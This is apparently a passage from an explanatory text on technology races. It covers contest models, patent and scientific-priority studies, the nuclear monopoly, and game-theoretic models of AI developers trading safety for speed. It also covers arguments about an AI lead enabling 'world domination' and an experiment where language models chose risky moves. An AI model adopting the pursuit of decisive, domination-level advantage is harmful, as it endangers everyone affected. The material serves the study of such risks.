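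2. **One firm ahead.** The leader needs one step and the laggard two. If the leader wins the round, it gets 100 million. If it loses, the firms are level and its prospects are worth 25 million, so the round is worth 75 million to it. The laggard can only win the right to compete on level terms, which is worth 25 million. The leader therefore spends 14.1 million and the laggard 4.7 million, and the leader wins the round three times out of four. The leader's position is worth 67.2 million and the laggard's only 1.6 million.
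3. **The start.** The first round decides which firm gets the position worth 67.2 million and which gets the one worth 1.6 million. The difference is 65.6 million, and each firm spends a quarter of that, or 16.4 million.

The trailing firm spends a third as much as the leader, although the two are equally capable and only one step apart. Its chance of winning the patent has fallen to one in eight. Over the whole race, the two firms together spend 64 million on average, compared with 50 million in a single lottery contest for the same patent. They spend the most when they are level and near the finish.

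If each round is an all-pay auction, the laggard gives up entirely. When the firms are level with one step to go, they expect to spend the whole value of the patent between them, so reaching that position is worth nothing to either. A laggard therefore has no reason to catch up, and the leader can finish while spending almost nothing. Because the first round decides the race, the firms spend 100 million on average in that round and stop competing afterward. A later observer would see what looks like a calm monopoly, even though the firms have already wasted the entire value of the prize.

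A lead is less secure when rivals can leapfrog instead of following the same path step by step. In the lottery version, if the laggard has a 50% chance, when it wins a round, of having found a shortcut that completes both its steps at once, winning the round is worth 62.5 million to it instead of 25 million. The laggard then raises its spending from 4.7 million to 15.2 million, and the leader raises its own from 14.1 million to 21.3 million. The laggard's chance of getting the patent rises from one in eight to nearly one in three.

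Falling behind does not discourage people in a commons as it can in a winner-take-all race, because a fisher who has caught little by midsummer can sell his next tonne for as much as a fisher who has already filled his hold.

### Why a laggard gambles

In the last example the shortcut appeared by luck, but a laggard can often choose how much its work depends on luck. Suppose a firm needs three more steps to win and has time for only one more round of work before its rival finishes. A proven method would give it two steps for certain. An untried method would give it either four steps or none, with equal probability. Both methods yield two steps on average, but the proven one always leaves the firm one step short, while the untried one wins half the time.

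The firm would accept much worse odds than these. If the untried method worked only one time in ten, it would yield 0.4 steps on average, a fifth of what the proven method yields, but it would still be the firm's only way to win. The leader has the opposite incentive, because if steady progress is enough to win, an untried method only adds a risk of losing.

Now suppose a sponsor pays each firm 5 million dollars for every step it completes. The proven method earns 10 million. The untried one earns 20 million or nothing, which also averages 10 million, so the firm gains nothing by gambling and won't gamble if it dislikes risk. If the firms instead divide a fixed prize in proportion to their progress, the gamble is slightly worse than the proven method, because each further step adds less to a firm's share than the one before.

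An all-or-nothing prize can therefore make a risky method attractive even to a firm that dislikes risk. In this example, a failed gamble harms only the firm that takes it, whereas carelessness with a shared hazard would endanger everyone.

### A speed race with a private risk

In earlier tournament experiments, people often took more risk when their chance of winning was low or when the winner took a larger share of the prize, though the effect varied with the details of the contest. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) review these experiments in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, their own study of how people recruited online chose between speed and caution.

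In their own experiment, two participants played rival companies developing a technology. In every round each chose Safe, which advanced their company by 1 step, or Unsafe, which advanced it by 1.5. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units of experimental money, worth 2 pounds, and tied players got 50 units each. Players also earned small amounts in every round:

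| Choices in a round | You earn | Your rival earns |
|---|---|---|
| Both Safe | 1 | 1 |
| You Safe, your rival Unsafe | 0.6 | 2.4 |
| You Unsafe, your rival Safe | 2.4 | 0.6 |
| Both Unsafe | 2 | 2 |

At the end of the race, a winner who had chosen Unsafe might suffer a setback and lose all their earnings from it. The chance of a setback was the fraction of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. Tied players faced the same risk, but a player who finished behind did not. A player who was behind thus had two reasons to hurry, because they needed the extra steps and would face the risk only if they caught up.

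The rules give the players conflicting incentives. In a nine-round race, the average length, with a maximum risk of 90 per cent, each player earns 59 units if both always choose Safe. If only one switches to Unsafe for a single round, that player wins the whole prize with only a 10 per cent risk of losing it, and earns 99 units on average. If both always choose Unsafe, each averages about 7 units. When the maximum risk is only 10 per cent, two players who always choose Unsafe average 61 units each, slightly more than two who always choose Safe.

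Fernández Domingos and Han registered their predictions before collecting data. They expected people to choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent. They also expected a player's general attitude to risk, measured beforehand with a choice between gambles, to predict their choices. The data supported neither prediction. The main regressions used 2,888 choices made by 338 participants from the second round onwards. In this sample, players chose Unsafe 55.8 per cent of the time when the maximum risk was 60 per cent and 56.4 per cent when it was 90 per cent.

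They added the group with a maximum risk of 10 per cent later. Its players chose Unsafe 64.0 per cent of the time, significantly more than in the other two groups. But South Africans made up 69 per cent of this group and 23 per cent of the group at 60 per cent risk. When the regressions control for nationality and other characteristics, the differences between risk levels are no longer significant.

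The experiment's main findings come from exploratory analyses, which look for patterns that nobody had predicted. In the clearest pattern, the odds that a player would choose Unsafe were about 2.3 times as high if the rival had just done so, controlling for the player's own last move, the gap between the two players and the first-round choice. But some pairs may simply have been more inclined to choose Unsafe than others. Fernández Domingos and Han had registered a type of regression that gives each pair its own baseline. In that regression, the link is weaker for a player who had just chosen Safe, and it narrowly misses the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.057).

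The evidence about falling behind is more fragile than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each step by which a player trailed raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third. This result is barely significant (p = 0.048), and it loses significance if the regression omits the player's first-round choice (p = 0.113). Among players who had chosen Unsafe in the previous round, the combined coefficients imply the opposite pattern, with those further ahead slightly more likely to choose it again.

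Fernández Domingos and Han also simulated a population in which successful strategies spread. Some members always chose Safe, some always chose Unsafe, and the others opened with Safe or Unsafe and then copied their rival's last move. When members responded strongly to earnings, the most common strategy was to always choose Unsafe at a maximum risk of 10 per cent, to open with Unsafe and then copy at 60 per cent, and to open with Safe and then copy at 90 per cent. The simulation matched the human choices best when members responded only weakly to earnings and sometimes switched strategies at random. Either the participants did not work out how much the risk would reduce their earnings, or they cared about something else.

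The design limits what these results can show about all-or-nothing prizes. Every participant competed against a rival for an indivisible prize, so there is no comparison group with a shared prize or without a rival. Choosing Unsafe also guaranteed an extra half-step, whereas the laggard in the earlier example gambled on how far it would get.

### The same race played by language models

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, August 2026) repeated the experiment with large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, as the players. Fernández Domingos and Han were among the co-authors. Seven models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each played against copies of themselves under the same rules. Pham and colleagues then tested which facts about the race best predicted a player's next choice.

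| Player | Share of Unsafe choices in the first five rounds | Best predictor of the next choice |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | Gap between the players |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | Rival's last move |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | Maximum risk |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | None stands out |
| Humans | 56% | Rival's last move |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 73% | Maximum risk |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 83% | Maximum risk |

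The seventh model, Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite, also chose Unsafe most of the time. GPT-5.4-nano came closest to the human average but showed little of people's tendency to follow the rival's last move. Claude Sonnet 5 followed that move about as much as people did, but chose Unsafe less than half as often as they did. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was 10 per cent and almost never when it was 90 per cent, which was closer to the sharp change in the simulated population than the human participants' behaviour was. People's play also varied much more than the models' did. Pham and colleagues found eleven common patterns by grouping similar sequences of play. All eleven occurred among the humans, while three of them accounted for 95 per cent of GPT-5-nano's games.

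A model can make plausible moves without keeping track of the game. Pham and colleagues tested this on a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time, but correctly worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22 per cent of the time and the expected payoff only 17 per cent of the time. Because Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was not among the seven models, these results don't show how well those models followed the race.

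The wording of the instructions also strongly affected the models' choices. Pham and colleagues told some models that their company's executive was cautious and others that the executive welcomed risk. Moving from the most cautious description to the boldest raised the share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Among the human participants, measured attitudes to risk had almost no connection with how they played. The models' choices are therefore better evidence of how they respond to a particular prompt than of any settled attitude to risk.

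Races with three to five players gave mixed evidence on whether players who fall behind choose Unsafe more often. With no description of the executive, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 33 per cent of the time when it was last and 20 per cent of the time when it was leading. With the boldest descriptions, the order reversed, to 50 per cent when last and 63 per cent when leading. Pham and colleagues suggest that this may be because Unsafe moves are faster, so players who were already choosing Unsafe are more likely to be in the lead.

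The same process could affect the human results. If players who favour Unsafe tend to take the lead, a comparison of leaders and laggards will understate any effect of falling behind. An experiment could isolate that effect by giving randomly chosen players a head start, but in both studies everyone started level.

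## How much the winner of a technology race really takes

In the speed race that people and language models played, the player in front at the end got the whole prize because the experimenters had chosen that rule. Outside the laboratory the loser often keeps something, which changes how much it makes sense to spend on winning. Suppose that the winner of a lottery contest gets W and the loser gets L. A party that spends x and has a chance p of winning can expect

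pW + (1 − p)L − x = L + p(W − L) − x

Both parties are sure of at least L, so they compete only for the difference, W − L, called the *winner's premium*. If the drug firm that files second could still earn 60 million dollars from a variant of the drug, the premium on the 100-million-dollar patent would be 40 million. The two firms would then spend a total of 20 million instead of 50 million.

### Scientists beaten to publication

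*Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2025) measured the premium for publishing first in structural biology, where researchers work out the shapes of proteins. A protein structure has one right answer, so a second paper on it mostly confirms the first. Journals require authors to deposit each structure in the public Protein Data Bank before publication. The database keeps it secret until about the time the paper appears, usually two to six months later.

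Hill and Stein looked for races in which two or more teams had deposited the same structure before any of them could see a rival's. They found 1,611 between 1999 and 2017, involving about 5 per cent of all projects, and counted the team whose structure came out first as the winner.

In one race, a team at Leiden University collected its data seven months before a team at the University of California, Irvine. But Irvine deposited its structure a week before Leiden, and the database released Irvine's structure two months before Leiden's. Irvine's paper appeared in *Science* and received 52 citations in five years, while Leiden's appeared in the *Journal of Molecular Biology* and received 39.

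| Outcome | Winners | Losers (estimated) |
|---|---|---|
| Published at all | 88% | 85% |
| Published in one of ten leading journals | 32% | 26% |
| Citations in the first five years | 29 | 23 |
| Among the most-cited tenth of papers | 15% | 11% |

The loser's paper thus gets about 44 per cent of the two papers' combined citations, whereas it would get none under a winner-take-all model. Winners came from top-50 universities slightly more often than losers did, but adjusting for such differences barely changes the estimates. Most of the citation gap comes from journal placement, since the loser's citation penalty falls from 21 per cent to 4 per cent among papers in the same journal.

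The winner of a race can still receive the smaller share of the citations. Hill and Stein find that a well-known laboratory receives 65 per cent of them when it beats an obscure one, while an obscure laboratory that beats a well-known one receives only 46 per cent.

However, citations to a single paper understate how much a scientist loses by being scooped. In the five years after being scooped, scientists wrote papers that received 20 per cent fewer citations than the winners' papers, and for newcomers to the field the gap was 34 per cent. The main estimates also cover only teams that had already finished their work. Teams that lost after their first experiments but before depositing a structure took 1.4 years longer to deposit than those in the main sample, and often broadened their projects. A team that gave up at that stage would not appear in the database.

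A scooped biologist keeps so much of the reward partly because nobody can forbid a second paper. The winner of a technology race may have stronger ways to keep rivals out: a legal right, customers who find it hard to leave, a technical lead that speeds up further progress, or the power to stop competitors.

### Legal exclusion

On 14 February 1876, Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed papers for a telephone at the patent office. Bell got the patent, and few people now remember Gray. *Does Winning a Patent Race lead to more follow-on Innovation?* (Thompson and Kuhn, 2017) opens with this story and then shows that most patent races have less lopsided outcomes.

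The United States patent office normally keeps an application secret for 18 months, so two firms can file for the same invention without knowing about each other. Thompson and Kuhn identify a race when an examiner rejects part of an application because another firm had claimed the same thing less than 18 months earlier. By this measure, 10 to 11 per cent of patents are in races.

A patent application contains many separate claims, and the loser forfeits only those that overlap with the winner's. In April 2005, Cardiac Pacemakers applied to patent a method of detecting events in the heart, and Pacesetter applied to patent a related one eight months later. The examiner rejected some of Pacesetter's claims, but both companies received patents. Across all the races, 67 per cent of losers still obtained a patent, usually a narrower one. The other 33 per cent abandoned their applications, compared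 with about 12 per cent of winners.

Thompson and Kuhn estimate the effect of winning by comparing firms that filed for patents within six months of each other, when small accidents could have decided the order. Winners were 11 per cent more likely to do related research afterwards, and did 14 per cent more of it. Winning had no detectable effect on a firm's overall profits or research budget, since large companies win and lose many such races.

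*Beyond the finish line* (Hong, 2024) proposes that losing a patent race drives a firm to innovate more than winning does, because the losing firm's managers worry about the consequences of losing. Such a firm can still neglect the project it lost while working harder on others.

These averages may not apply to the most valuable patents. In a later talk, Thompson and Kuhn (2019) cited an estimate that two-thirds of patents are worth less than $650,000, so the typical patent is worth far less than a successful drug. Their method also misses races in which one firm quit before filing, and firms have the most reason to quit early when losing would leave them with nothing.

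A patent's advantage lasts until the patent expires, if courts enforce it and rivals cannot achieve the same result in another way. Thompson and Kuhn note that patents are thought to be easier to enforce in biotechnology than in computing. In biotechnology, 5 per cent of patents are in races, compared with 16 per cent in computing. Firms may avoid races when they could not carry on after losing, but Thompson and Kuhn say the reason is unclear.

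### Market lock-in

Suppose a new spreadsheet program is worth 20 dollars a year more to each user than the established one. A user who switches alone can no longer exchange files with colleagues, which costs that user 50 dollars a year. Nobody switches alone, although everyone would be 20 dollars a year better off if they all switched together. The users are in a stag hunt, and the established program keeps its market as long as each user expects the others to stay.

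The firm that benefits from lock-in may not be the one that arrived first, because a head start helps only if it brings in enough users before a rival appears. Sony began selling its Betamax video recorder in 1975, a year before JVC launched the rival VHS format. VHS attracted more manufacturers and buyers, video shops stocked more films for it, and Betamax lost the market.

Lock-in fades when people can easily switch without waiting for others, for example because the new program can read the old one's files. A large employer can also switch thousands of users at once. Sometimes a new technology makes the old network worthless, as the DVD eventually did to VHS.

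### Leads that compound

A technical lead compounds when the technology helps build its successor. The lead can then become more valuable even if the time gap between the leader and its rivals does not grow.

Suppose two laboratories take the same path and one is four months behind. If each laboratory's pace depends only on what it has already built, the follower repeats every step four months after the leader, however fast they both go. But the faster they go, the more progress the leader makes in those four months. At today's pace, the leader is ahead by four months' worth of progress. If their technology later makes research ten times as fast, that four-month lead will amount to 40 months of progress at today's pace.

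The follower can shorten the delay by copying, buying or stealing the leader's discoveries, because it then doesn't have to repeat the leader's failed attempts. The leader can lengthen the delay by keeping its best tools to itself or by spending its earnings on equipment the follower cannot afford. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, the pace of progress may never rise much, in which case a four-month delay will remain a modest lead.

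### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States exploded the first atomic bomb in July 1945 and dropped two on Japan that August. It was the only country with the weapon for four years, but it did not stop its main rival, the Soviet Union, from building one and testing it on 29 August 1949.

The Americans could not keep the knowledge of how to build an atomic bomb to themselves. Once the bomb had worked, everyone knew it was possible, and much of the physics was already public. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, passed details of the design to Soviet intelligence, and the first Soviet bomb closely copied the design of the one dropped on Nagasaki. The United States and Britain also tried to control the world's supply of uranium, but the Soviet Union obtained ore at home and in eastern Europe.

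Stopping the Soviet project by force would have meant another major war. The United States had about nine bombs in mid-1946 and about 50 in mid-1948, too few to be sure of a quick victory over such a large country, and the Soviet army could have overrun much of western Europe. Some Americans called for a preventive war, but President Truman's government did not start one. The nuclear monopoly may have made Soviet leaders more cautious, but it did not deter them from blockading West Berlin in 1948.

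American officials also misjudged how long their lead would last. In July 1949, the Central Intelligence Agency still considered mid-1953 the most likely date for a Soviet bomb.

The power to stop rivals therefore secures a prize only if the winner can use it before the others catch up, with consequences it will accept. A larger arsenal or a more ruthless government might have produced a different result, and we can't tell from one case how often such a monopoly would fail.

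### The case for a decisive lead in AI

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) introduced the term *decisive strategic advantage*. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) quotes his definition, a lead "sufficient to enable [one] to achieve complete world domination". A company or country with such an advantage could take the whole prize and prevent any later race.

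The argument that an AI race could be winner-take-all is that the leader's advantage would compound and that the leader could then stop its rivals. AI systems that can do AI research would help to build better systems, which would speed up the research again. They could also copy themselves, so the number of researchers would depend on the supply of computers rather than on hiring. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) describe similar feedback in chip design and manufacture. They suggest that the current use of AI coding agents in AI engineering is arguably an early stage of this process.

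In a 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite, more than half the experts thought it at least as likely as not that technological progress would become more than ten times as fast in the five years after AI outperforms people at most tasks. At that pace, a lead of a few months would represent years of progress at the present rate.

The leader would still have to turn technical superiority into control over its rivals. Rendall and colleagues report fears that advanced AI could locate an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build an impenetrable missile defence. Either could disable a nuclear deterrent, so the leader would no longer face the kind of consequences that made a preventive war so unattractive in the 1940s. They cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could defeat such attempts, even by an AI far more intelligent than people.

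### The case against it

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that any single advance will give its owner control over rivals slightly behind. They imagine AI capability progressing through numbered levels. A country at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. To dominate its rivals, the leader would need a large lead, and they give several reasons why it may be unable to gain one.

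Catching up may be easier than staying ahead. If each increase in data and computing power yields a smaller improvement than the last, the leader must spend more on its next improvement than a follower spends to reach the leader's current level. A follower can also train its system on answers from the leader's system, a method called *distillation*. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum acknowledge that more efficient algorithms could offset the diminishing returns, especially if AI systems discover them.

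Rivals can also steal a model. A thief who copies its *weights*, the numbers a model learns in training, gets a working system if they have the skill and the computers to run it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a scale of five security levels, the highest of which can withstand a determined attack by a powerful state. They put AI companies at level two or three and think the companies are very unlikely to reach level four or five with a few months of work. But a theft yields only the model that exists at the time, so a thief would have to keep stealing to keep up with a fast-moving leader.

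A country that expects to lose everything can also sabotage or bomb the leader's data centres. That makes a decisive lead harder to obtain, but the race more dangerous for both sides. Even without an attack, the leader's military advantage may be limited, because military power depends partly on how many weapons a country can manufacture, and factories may improve more slowly than software.

The last objection is that no country may end up with the advantage, because a developer that rushes through a rapid series of improvements may lose control of its own system. This risk lowers the real value of finishing first, but it will restrain only competitors who believe it exists.

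Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that none of these considerations is conclusive. They assign a lower payoff to racing alone, making it no better than mutual restraint, but that payoff is their judgement and nobody has measured it.

### How long AI leads last now

The research organisation Epoch AI combines results from many tests into one score for each AI model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (July 2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for roughly a year after its release in March 2023, longer than any model since. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. The lead then changed hands 17 times, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, with a median stay at the top of about seven weeks.

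Some of those changes probably happened when a company replaced its own leading model. Globaia, which uses Epoch AI's data but shows somewhat different scores, counts only 12 times since March 2023 that the lead passed from one laboratory to another. A company can therefore hold the lead longer than any of its models.

A second measure compares closed models, which customers can use only through the developer, with open-weight models, which anyone can download. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points on its index, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. An earlier Epoch AI estimate was three months and 7 points.

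Later tests of particular skills found longer lags. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly (September 2026) and six to seven months on cyber capabilities (October). These tests cover narrower skills than the index, so they do not show that the overall lag has grown. But the overall figure may be too low, because *How far behind are open models* found that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

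All these figures are evidence against the idea that today's leader is already out of reach. They are much weaker evidence about a later lead, because the lag would look the same until any acceleration in research was under way. A follower four months behind will remain a close competitor if progress continues at its present pace, but if research accelerates tenfold, the same four months will be a much larger gap in capability.

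A lag in months also measures how long ago a closed model reached the follower's level, which may differ from the time the follower needs to reach the current frontier. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) calculated that in June 2026 the open model GLM-5.2, which scored 51 on a different index, matched a closed model from 3.4 months earlier. The best closed model already scored 60.

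The conditions that let followers catch up could also change. If a developer stopped selling access to its best model, distillation would become harder and outsiders could no longer test how far ahead the developer was. Scores on these indexes also do not show how large a lead in points would disable a nuclear deterrent, or whether any lead would.

### Why belief in a large prize is enough

Competitors choose their effort before they know what winning will bring, so they respond to the premium they expect. If the two drug firms wrongly believe the loser will get nothing, they will spend 50 million dollars between them to win a premium worth only 40 million.

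Structural biologists appear to make a similar mistake. Hill and Stein surveyed 822 of them, who on average put the chance of being scooped between submitting a paper and publishing it at 27 per cent. In the database, it was about 3 per cent. They also expected a scooped paper to lose 59 per cent of its citations, when the measured loss was 21 per cent. In a lottery contest, competitors who overestimated the premium that much would put nearly three times as much effort into being first as those who estimated it correctly. However, only about one in eleven of the scientists invited took part in the survey, and those who worry most about being scooped may have been more likely to answer.

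Hill and Stein (2024) argue in a companion study, *Race to the Bottom*, that the most promising projects attract the most competitors and are therefore the most rushed. Kellogg Insight's *Scientists Don’t Want to Get Scooped—and It’s Hurting Science* (2025) reports that scientists in the most competitive races deposited their structures two months sooner than those working on less important proteins, and did lower-quality work. The two studies do not establish whether the scientists with the most exaggerated fears also hurried the most.

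Governments have to act on forecasts of what winning an AI race would bring, because nobody has won one yet. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's claim that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", but judge that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. If American leaders speed up because they expect China to race, Chinese leaders may conclude that they could lose everything by holding back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that a race could begin this way, as a self-fulfilling prophecy, even if no lead would be decisive.

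## Trading safety for speed when a disaster would hit everyone

A dangerous technology race is both a contest and a commons problem. The competitors want a prize that only one of them can win, and each can increase the risk of a disaster that would harm them all by hurrying.

Suppose two firms are racing for a patent worth 100 million dollars, and each could save a month by skipping a test. A firm that skips it alone raises its chance of winning from 50 to 60 per cent, a gain of 10 million dollars on average. Skipping the test also adds a 1 per cent chance of an accident that would cost each firm 300 million and the public 3 billion. The firm's own expected loss from an accident is only 3 million, so it skips the test. This reduces its rival's expected winnings by 10 million and adds an expected accident loss of 3 million for the rival and 30 million for the public. If the rival skips the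 test too, each firm's chance of winning returns to 50 per cent, but each now faces about a 2 per cent chance of losing 300 million.

The firms take the risk both because they are competing for the patent and because most of the damage would fall on others. If a lottery awarded the patent regardless of speed, skipping the test would only add risk, so neither firm would skip it. A firm that had to pay for all the damage would not skip it either, because its expected bill of 36 million would exceed the 10 million it hoped to gain.

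### Racing to the precipice

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, worked out how much safety rational competitors would give up. They had in mind teams trying to build the first very powerful AI, but they note that the model also fits other races in which finishing first brings a large advantage. It has four steps:

1. Each team draws a capability at random between 0 and a maximum, µ, with every value equally likely.
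2. Each team chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
3. A team's score is its capability minus its safety. The team with the highest score builds the AI first.
4. The winner's AI works with probability s. Otherwise it causes a disaster for everyone.

A working AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it, and a disaster is worth 0 to every team. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − e, where e is the *enmity* between them. Enmity is the winner's premium as a fraction of the prize. At an enmity of 0, a team does not mind who wins, and at 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

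The maximum capability, µ, determines how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. A team that drops all its precautions raises its score by 1. If µ is 4, that makes up for a capability gap of a quarter of the full range. If µ is 0.5, the least capable team can beat the most capable one by taking no precautions while the other takes all of them.

How much safety the teams choose depends on what they know about each other. Suppose first that there are two teams and neither knows any capabilities, even its own. They then choose the same level of safety. If one of them reduces its safety by a small amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s·e, so the team gains ε·s·e/µ. In return, it accepts an extra chance ε of disaster whenever it wins, which is half the time, so the cost is ε/2. The gain and the cost balance when

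s = µ/(2e)

If µ and e are both 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. Each team wins the race half the time, as it would if both took full precautions.

Now suppose each team knows its own capability, x, but not its rival's. In equilibrium, each team chooses s = x/(1 + e), up to the maximum of 1, so weaker teams take fewer precautions. The more capable team still wins, and the danger comes mainly from races where both teams are weak.

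If both capabilities are public, the outcome depends on the gap between them, Δ. A laggard can overtake a leader with safety s only by choosing a safety just below s − Δ. Overtaking would give it an expected payoff of about s − Δ, while letting the leader win would give it (1 − e)s. The laggard therefore stays behind if s is at most Δ/e, and the leader chooses this maximum, or 1 if Δ/e is larger than 1. If enmity, e, is 1 and the gap is 0.3, the leader chooses a safety of 0.3, which means a 70 per cent chance of disaster.

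Averaging over all the capabilities that two teams might draw gives the overall chance of disaster:

| What the teams know | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| No capabilities | 1 − µ/(2e), or zero once µ reaches 2e |
| Their own capability | 1 − 2µ/(3(1 + e)), or (1 + e)²/(3µ²) once µ reaches 1 + e |
| Both capabilities | 1 − µ/(3e), or e(3µ − e)/(3µ²) once µ reaches e |

The next table applies these formulas to a few values.

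| Enmity (e) | Importance of skill (µ) | No capabilities known | Own capability known | Both capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 0% | 5% | 12% |

The risk falls as skill becomes more important and as enmity declines. In every row, it is lowest when the teams know nothing. In the second row, where µ is 2, a team that does not know its capability takes full precautions, because on average cutting them would win too few extra races to justify the danger. But a team that knows its capability is 0.5 knows it will probably lose, so it cuts its safety to 0.25.

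The race is usually more dangerous when teams know each other's capability as well as their own, because two strong teams may discover that they are nearly level. When teams know only their own capability, a dangerous winner is likely only if both are weak. For large µ, the chance that both are weak falls as 1/µ², while the chance that they are close together falls only as 1/µ. When enmity and µ are both low, it is safer for teams to know each other's capability. With an enmity of 0.5, this holds until µ reaches about 1.7. The abstract of *Racing to the Precipice* states that more information increases the danger and omits this exception.

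Additional teams also tend to raise the risk. With an enmity of 1 and µ equal to 2, going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster from 0 to 60 per cent when no capabilities are known, from 33 to 67 per cent when teams know their own, and from 42 to 67 per cent when they know everyone's. When no capabilities are known, a team's own safety cuts can harm it only if it wins. With five teams this happens one time in five instead of one time in two, while cutting safety adds as much to the chance of winning as before. When all capabilities are known, the risk rises because the top two of five teams are usually closer in capability than two teams would be. Private knowledge is again an exception if µ is 10. Five teams are then safer than two, with a risk of 0.5 per cent instead of 1.3, because it is unlikely that all five are weak.

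### When a small lead does not settle the race

In this model the team with the higher score always wins, however small its lead, and only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. Emery, Park and Trager (2022) relaxed both assumptions in a preliminary draft, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

In this model, each of two teams has a chance of winning that depends on the difference between their scores, multiplied by a decisiveness m. Because the formula uses differences, its values of m are not comparable with those for the contests described earlier. When m is 6, a team that leads by 0.1 wins about 65 per cent of the time, and one that leads by 0.5 wins about 95 per cent. As m grows without limit, the model becomes that of Armstrong and colleagues.

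Emery and colleagues suggest that a race to build advanced AI would be highly decisive if progress came mainly from running known algorithms on more computers. It would be less decisive if researchers still had to find the right algorithm, because a well-equipped laboratory could spend years on the wrong one.

Less decisive races are safer under most conditions, because cutting precautions does less to improve a team's chances. Decisiveness (m) also changes the effect of making teams' capabilities public. Two teams that learn they are far apart have little reason to cut corners, and they quickly become more careful as m falls. Only teams that learn they are nearly level keep taking large risks. Teams that know only their own capability can never rule out a close race, so they become more careful more slowly. In a simulation with an enmity of 0.9 and µ equal to 1.44, publishing everyone's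 capabilities makes the race more dangerous when m is above about 6 and safer when m is below that.

For the same enmity and µ, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give a risk of about 49 per cent whether knowledge of capabilities is private or public. So keeping capabilities secret does not always reduce the risk, even when the higher score always wins.

Emery and colleagues still find that teams are at least as safe when they know nothing as in either of the other conditions. But they regard complete ignorance as unrealistic, because a laboratory usually has some idea of how well it is doing. Armstrong and colleagues thought complete ignorance nearly described AI research in 2013, when people knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. In both models, a team's beliefs about an unknown rival are right on average, whereas real competitors can think a rival is much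 closer than it is. Emery and colleagues attribute the American decision to press on with the atomic bomb partly to uncertainty about how far Germany had got.

Their second change lets the loser's carelessness contribute to the risk. This makes teams less careful, because each can rely partly on the other's precautions. Suppose neither team knows any capabilities, enmity is 0.9, and the winner and the loser contribute equally to the risk. The teams then choose 45 per cent less safety than they would if only the winner's conduct mattered, unless they were already taking full precautions. If a team loses, its precautions mostly protect a rival's success, which it values very little.

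### Rivals who fear disaster more than they value winning

Haste can benefit developers as a group even when they share a hazard. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) shows this with a model whose rules resemble those of the speed-race experiment. Suppose careless work is 1.5 times as fast as careful work but has a probability p of ending in a disaster that wipes out a developer's winnings. If all developers are careless, the prize arrives in two-thirds of the time, so they earn 1.5 times as much per year unless disaster strikes. As a group, they gain from carelessness if 1.5 × (1 − p) is more than 1, which is true when p is below 33 per cent.

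Individual developers tolerate much more risk than is best for the group. Against a careless rival, a careless developer gets half the prize on average and a careful one gets nothing. Against a careful rival, a careless developer gets the whole prize and a careful one gets half. Across both cases, the careless developer gets three times as much. Developers in the model copy whatever earns more, so carelessness spreads when the risk of disaster, p, is below about 78 per cent, the point at which 3 × 1.5 × (1 − p) equals 1. Between 33 and 78 per cent, carelessness spreads even though all the developers would be better off if everyone were careful. Han and colleagues call this range the "dilemma zone" and report that the result also holds if the disaster strikes every participant.

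Developers in this model lose only their potential earnings in a disaster, so the thresholds are too high for a disaster that could kill people. In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, Polborn (2025) considers competitors who fear a catastrophe much more than they want to win. His example is the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb. In 1942 some of its physicists worried that a nuclear explosion might set off a chain reaction in the air or the oceans and end life on Earth. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, later wrote that it would have been better to "accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk that. But he eventually agreed to continue if the chance was below about three in a million, and calculations put it slightly lower. Polborn doubts that anyone could know the chance that precisely, because the main danger was that the calculations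 had left something out. Bomb designers later made that kind of mistake with a hydrogen bomb, which released two and a half times as much energy as they had calculated.

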